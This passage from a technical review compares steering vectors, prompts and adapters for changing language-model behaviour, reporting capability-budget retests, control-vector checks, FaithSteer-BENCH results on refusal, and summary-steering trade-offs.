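| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on new questions (12.4 percentage points) as on the questions used for selection (12.5). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

Many of those failures may come from noise. Suppose steering changes the result on 90 of 1,500 questions, half becoming right and half wrong. The true loss is zero, but the lower bound is about −1.2 points, which fails a 1-point budget. The rule also tends to pick settings that only just passed, and some of those will fail on new questions by chance. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious bounds. With samples of this size, 3 points is the smallest of the three budgets that gives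 a useful answer.

### Is it the direction or just the disturbance?

A change in behaviour could be a side effect of disturbing the model, so Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each:

- Random vectors of the same length.
- Vectors built from the same examples, but with the labels "shows the behaviour" and "shows the opposite" randomly swapped.
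- Random vectors scaled to disturb next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

The real vectors changed behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. Going by Raj's per-model figures, the real vector beat nearly all its controls in 105 of 109 settings when the controls were random vectors of equal length, in 92 when they were random vectors with equal disturbance, and in 79 when they were vectors made with swapped labels. Swapped-label vectors are probably the hardest to beat because they are still built from real differences between answers, so some point partly towards the behaviour by chance.

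### What the budget leaves unprotected

The protected benchmarks all consist of multiple-choice questions that the model answers without writing any reasoning. On MMLU and ARC, it picks an option. On HellaSwag, Raj compares the average log-probabilities the model gives to the prepared endings.

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. Stronger pushes, relative to the usual size of the activations, tended to cause larger losses on both tests.

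This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that a multiple-choice budget can miss damage to written reasoning. But the test used only 64 maths problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The average also includes the 15 steered settings that had already failed the retest, so those that passed may have lost less.

In open-ended text, steering against refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 out of 4, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Raj computed these averages without the answers that never ended, although developers would want to see such failures in the results. The unending answers all came from two settings on Llama 3.1. Steering against refusal produced 7 in 24 prompts, and steering towards hallucination produced 5 in 24.

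Raj tested only vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition, but the rule would work for any method. An evaluator could try equal numbers of prompt wordings, adapter multipliers and steering strengths, because the best of twenty candidates will usually look better than the best of three. The evaluator could then discard the candidates that are over budget and compare the best remaining candidate of each type on new questions.

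The protected set should also include problems that need written working, and it should contain many more than 64 problems. If steering changes the result on 15% of the problems, a set of 64 has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, which is too large to check a 3-point budget. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 2,600 problems.

### One strength, three tests

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, also freeze one strength per method, but they choose the one with the strongest effect on behaviour and check the costs afterwards. A setting has to pass three tests:

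- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy also has to rise by 5 points, with little variation between inputs.
- **Utility:** average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** the target answer keeps at least 80% of its probability under every change to the prompt, such as a new role or a different answer format.

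The paper compares Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) on refusal, using four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control test. CAA passed the utility test on all four models, and ITI failed it on all four.

In one of these results, the two methods happen to have an equal effect. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA and ITI both raised the average probability of refusing from 0.65 to 0.77, but accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks rose by 1.5 points with CAA and fell by 11.25 with ITI. The method of finding a vector can therefore matter a lot even when the effect on behaviour is the same. The two effects may not be exactly equal, because the reported accuracies for behaviour are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each behaviour was tested with only about 50 questions.

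The control and robustness results are harder to interpret. To pass the control test, models that already refuse often must improve a lot, and models that rarely refuse must improve even more. On Gemma 7B, CAA raised the probability by 0.16, but only to 0.58.

The hardest change to the prompt was encoding the question in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. This lowered the probabilities for both methods to about 0.5, the same as guessing between two options. Small models may be unable to decode the question, regardless of steering.

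The scoring also favours weak steering. The only setting to pass the robustness test was CAA on Gemma 7B, where the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, or 83% of its original value. Llama 2 7B Chat failed because its probability started higher, at 0.77, and fell to 0.51, or 66% of its original value.

### A prompt and a vector together

Developers can combine a prompt with a steering vector. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tried prompts, steering vectors and both together on summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers. They tried to change a summary's topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity, using 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

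Steering was stronger than prompting on small models and about as strong on large ones, because prompting gained more from model size. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 on a scale of −1 to 1. Prompting for optimism raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2.

Prompting hardly affected quality, while steering at strengths above 2 clearly damaged it in every model. The models began to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article, before the text became repetitive. These inventions resemble the invented premises that Cox and colleagues found in steered reasoning. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

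Combining a prompt with a vector gave the best balance, provided the steering was moderate. On Gemma 3 12B, the combination with a vector strength of 0.5 changed sentiment by about as much as the vector alone did at 1.5.

On one small Qwen model, steering combined with a topic prompt lowered summary quality more than steering alone at the same strength, especially at strengths above 1. But the combination also had a larger effect, so comparing the two at equal strength is misleading. A fairer test would plot quality against topical focus for each method and compare them at the same focus, which Braun and colleagues don't report.

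Their quality scores may also overstate the damage. One set measures similarity to a reference summary, so those scores fall somewhat when steering makes a summary more cheerful or simpler, as intended.

### Which method each comparison favours

| Comparison | Method it favours | Models and task |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, 2025 methods | A prompt, clearly so only on the larger model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including a concept in a short answer |
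| Combined score, later methods | Steering trained to imitate a prompt at every layer | The same |
| Equal coherence | The same method, with prompts ahead of any single-layer vector | Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, personality traits |
| Capability budget | Moderate steering over strong steering, with no other method tested | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice behaviours |
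| Three tests at one strength | CAA over ITI | Four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, refusal |
| Summaries | A prompt with a moderate vector | 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summaries of up to 300 tokens |

AxBench is the only one of these comparisons that included LoRA, which did not come first when trained on 72 positive examples for each concept. That is too little evidence to reject adapters for a behaviour with thousands of good examples.

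For a developer working on one of these tasks, a prompt is the sensible place to start. If its effect is too weak, adding a moderate vector is likely to do less damage than replacing the prompt with a strong vector. For personality traits, a difference-of-averages vector at one layer is a poor choice on its own, since it was far behind prompting at equal coherence on all three models. The methods could rank differently for long reasoning, because none of these comparisons matched them on the quality of the model's written reasoning.
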